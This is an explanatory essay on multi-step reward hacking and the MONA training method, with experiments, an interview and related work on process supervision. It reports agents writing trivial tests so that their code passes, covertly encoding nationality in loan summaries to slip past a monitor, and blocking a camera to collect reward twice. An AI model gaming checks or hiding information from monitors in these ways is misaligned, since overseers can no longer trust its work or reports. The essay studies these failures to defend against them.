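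A duty is harder for an agent to avoid when the event that triggers it is outside the agent's control. In MENTOR, the duty to book a flight comes from the user's request, which exists whatever the agent does. Similarly, a duty to pay every invoice should begin when the invoice arrives. If it began only when the agent opened the invoice, the agent could avoid the duty by leaving its inbox unread.

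An agent can also make a required call that serves no purpose. In one benchmark that Anand and colleagues examined, an agent has to check a patient's insurance and other details, then register the patient using the results. The scorer ignored the calls' arguments, and 68% of the runs it counted as successful for an unguarded Qwen3 agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match the checks. With MENTOR's written advice, no successful run did this, because one of MENTOR's rules compares the two sets of values. Such a rule works when an earlier result determines the right argument. A rule for whether a search was sensible is much harder to write, so an agent that has to search and cite can search for anything and cite whatever comes back.

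## Judging each step on purpose: a defence against multi-step cheating

When a later reward counts towards an earlier step, an agent can learn to prepare, for example by asking for approval before deleting a file. But the same training reinforces any early step that leads to a high score, including one that makes the evaluator easier to fool later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, which means an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. A designer who notices the strategy can penalise it, but *MONA* aims for a training method that gives the agent no reason to learn it even if nobody notices.

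Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), trains the agent only on the reward for its current action. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful that action will be later.

### Two objectives side by side

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest average value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA looks for the action with the highest value of

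rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. The overseer has to make this forecast without checking what the action leads to.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program, and its reward for the program depends on passing its own tests.

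| First step | Overseer's score for the tests | Later score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Very easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Without discounting, ordinary training favours the easy tests, 1.8 to 1.5. MONA compares only 0.9 with 0.8, so it favours the thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't suspect a trick, as long as the easy tests look slightly worse to them.

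Farquhar and colleagues analysed the agent's incentives with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is, but no incentive to make itself harder to judge later.

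MONA can also provably do better than imitating an expert. If the approval equals the return the expert would expect after taking over from the agent, the best policy under MONA earns at least as much as the expert from every state. In practice, this relies on people being able to recognise a better move than they would have thought of themselves.

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that the overseer's judgement must not depend on the action's real consequences. But a reply below the post notes that the overseer sees the history of the run, so MONA does not confine the overseer to a snapshot.

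### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

**Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the program. The researchers told the first copy to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn.

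After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This held over ten training runs with each method.

**Deciding on loans.** The agent summarised a made-up loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A right decision received a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

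The MONA agent scored close to that limit. The ordinary agent scored nearly 1, which it could do only by passing on nationality in a form the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent would have earned more by mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. An agent may therefore conceal its reasons even when it isn't penalised for stating them.

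In the box-pushing task, an agent in a 4 × 4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects the box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Here the approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, sometimes with random errors added.

The small grid let the researchers try in-between versions of the method, in which the agent also maximised the rewards of the next few steps. The more steps this horizon covered, the more often the agent cheated. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. In another test, the agent started with a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA made it stop.

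*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the released data for the neural-network version of this task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent cheated in 0% of runs and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues built these small environments to bring out multi-step cheating, but ordinary training doesn't always lead to it. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled on honest competition, the same result as under MONA.

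### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA shifts planning from the training algorithm to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Misses benefits that the overseer can't see |
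| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The prediction may be high because the agent will cheat |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any cheat that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real outcome | Equivalent to ordinary training |

They tested one of the riskier options on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the agent received the resulting score as its approval. The agent soon learned to influence that copy with hints about nationality, although its training was still myopic.

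Filan (2025) explored this weakness further in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's developers. The danger is an overseer who foresees a plan's impressive results but not the cheating that produces them. An overseer who didn't foresee the results wouldn't reward the plan, and one who saw the cheating would reject it. For example, an agent might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without being able to tell how the company will make them. Lindner thought a person was unlikely to be in that position, but agreed that a prediction market could be.

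Filan also questioned the coding result. If the overseer had scored the tests only for correctness, easy and thorough tests would have received the same score, and MONA training would not have favoured either. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores anyway, as a person would. The team hadn't run a version that scored only correctness, so part of MONA's success there may come from the scoring model favouring thorough tests without being instructed to.

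How steps are defined matters too, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner advises making steps as long as possible, provided the agent can't do catastrophic harm or set up an irreversible plan within one.

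Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the box task with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is almost no evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

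*RLHS* (2025) instead shows evaluators a simulation of what happens after an AI consultant gives its advice. Compared with training on immediate feedback, this made the advice more useful and kept people satisfied. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help against flattery, which needs only one reply, but argue that it brings back the incentive for longer schemes. Both can be right. A customer who sees that a recommended product doesn't work will stop rewarding the sales talk, but training an agent on that later verdict also gives it a reason to influence the verdict.

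### The cost of plans that people understand

Training with MONA keeps an agent from learning plans that its overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly, and an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it.

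Filan doubted that this move was the best example, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they had seen it. A better example might be an opening that looks bad until you follow it for ten moves. To measure the loss in performance, Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and said the original work lacked a realistic test more than anything else.

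Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems did little serious reward hacking and better monitoring could catch most of it. They proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check. Agents have become much more capable since then, but the available experiments still don't show how much MONA would reduce their performance.

One part of MONA is already common. Lindner pointed out that developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single replies also optimise one step at a time. This makes consistency harder to train, but it also gives the chatbot no incentive to manipulate a customer over several replies.

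### Scoring reasoning steps or final answers

Researchers who train language models to reason have a related dispute over whether to score only the final answer (*outcome supervision*) or each step of the reasoning (*process supervision*). Outcome supervision rewards a model even when it reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that outcome supervision produced correct final answers with less labelling, but that correct reasoning required feedback on the steps (process supervision) or an approximation of it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used each method to train models that judge solutions, and process supervision did better at every amount of training data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*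 (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% and notes that the human labels were expensive.

Outcome rewards then became popular again. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) links this to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers used simple rules to compute its rewards. A program can check a mathematical answer with little computation and is hard to fool, whereas a learned judge of reasoning steps can make mistakes that the model learns to exploit. Step scores can also encourage needlessly long reasoning, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026).

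The human labels have become less of an obstacle. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that a small model trained on 3,200 solutions, labelled only as right or wrong overall, reached an F1 of 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests how well models find faulty steps. That beat every other trained step judge in the comparison.

Recent methods mostly combine the two kinds of reward. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the main problem as adding step scores without losing the reliability of a checked final answer. *TRACE* (2026) does this for agents that use tools by estimating the value of each prefix and crediting each tool call with the change. If a search raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, the search earns 0.2. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit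 for each step, in proportions that depend on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. In tests on household tasks and online shopping, it had the highest average success rate of the methods compared.

These methods help an agent learn faster, but they don't provide MONA's protection. If an early tool call sets up a cheat that the final check will miss, the call raises the expected score, so an accurate value estimate will give it credit. Having humans score each step doesn't prevent this if the algorithm still maximises the sum of the scores. The ordinary agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments received a score at every step and still cheated. Lindner told Filan that some researchers had once used "process supervision" to mean what is now called MONA, but that the term had come to mean only scoring each step.

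### Memory of the past and credit from the future

MONA seems to conflict with the case for judging whole runs. The rest of this section is reasoning from the definitions, not an experimental result. Much of the conflict seems to disappear if we separate what the judge remembers from how far back its rewards apply. A judge can know everything that has happened so far and still reward only the current action. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a judge with this kind of memory. The judge tracks whether an argument is still sound and estimates whether each new step breaks or repairs it.

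In this example, the rule is "never delete without approval", and an "approved" flag records whether the agent has approval. As before, an approved deletion earns a reward of 1 and an unapproved one earns −1. The agent has two steps, the flag is initially off, and the manager will approve any request.

| First step | Reward now | Best later reward | Ordinary total | MONA without a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
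| Ask for approval | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete at once | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

MONA can enforce the prohibition without foresight, because the agent is penalised at the forbidden step. But the agent has no reason to ask for approval, because the benefit of asking comes only later. If the overseer adds a reward of 0.5 for a sensible request, the agent will ask. Enforcing the prohibition therefore requires memory, and getting the file deleted also requires foresight from the agent or the overseer.

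Training an agent to plan ahead risks teaching it to mislead. Suppose a manager approves 60% of honest requests and 90% of misleading ones. Ordinary training values them at 0.6 and 0.9, so it favours the misleading ones. An overseer who scores the request itself can prefer the honest one, but an overseer who scores it by its chance of approval will favour the misleading one too.

Without a deadline, no prefix of a trajectory can prove that the agent broke the rule "answer every request". A monitor can still track which requests are outstanding and give a reward of 1 for each answer, as the reward machine did for coffee. If the agent can answer in one step, answering earns 1 immediately and anything else earns 0, so a myopic agent learns to answer.

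MONA runs into difficulty when an answer takes preparation. Suppose the agent must look up a record, draft a reply and send it, all within three steps of the request. If it wastes the first step, the monitor can report a violation only when the deadline passes, and MONA then penalises only the agent's last action, when it was already too late to meet the deadline. Ordinary training would carry the penalty back to the wasted step. Under MONA, the overseer has to recognise that looking up the record is useful and reward it at the time.

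| Requirement | What the monitor must remember | Who needs foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Don't delete without approval | Whether somebody has approved | Nobody |
| Get approval so that the file can be deleted | Whether somebody has approved | The agent or the overseer |
| Answer a request when one step is enough | Which requests are outstanding | Nobody, if each answer earns a reward |
| Answer by a deadline when it takes several steps | Which requests are outstanding, and since when | The agent or the overseer |

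A myopic agent would learn nothing about its earlier steps from a score given only at the end of a run, such as a compliance score. To use rules scored this way with MONA, a designer would have to turn them into rewards that a monitor gives at each step.

A compromise is to let each reward also reinforce the few steps before it. With a horizon of three steps, the agent could learn to look up the record, draft the reply and send it, but would get no credit for starting a scheme that is rewarded only after ten. This works only if honest work needs a shorter horizon than cheating. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the box task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, they could use longer horizons before the agent cheated. They add that designers should choose the horizon cautiously, because they won't normally know how many steps a cheat takes.

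MONA can also protect the monitor's memory from an agent that can set the "approved" flag itself. Ordinary training teaches the agent to set it, but under MONA, setting the flag earns no reward at that step unless the overseer approves of the action. The protection fails if the agent can set the flag and delete the file in a single step.
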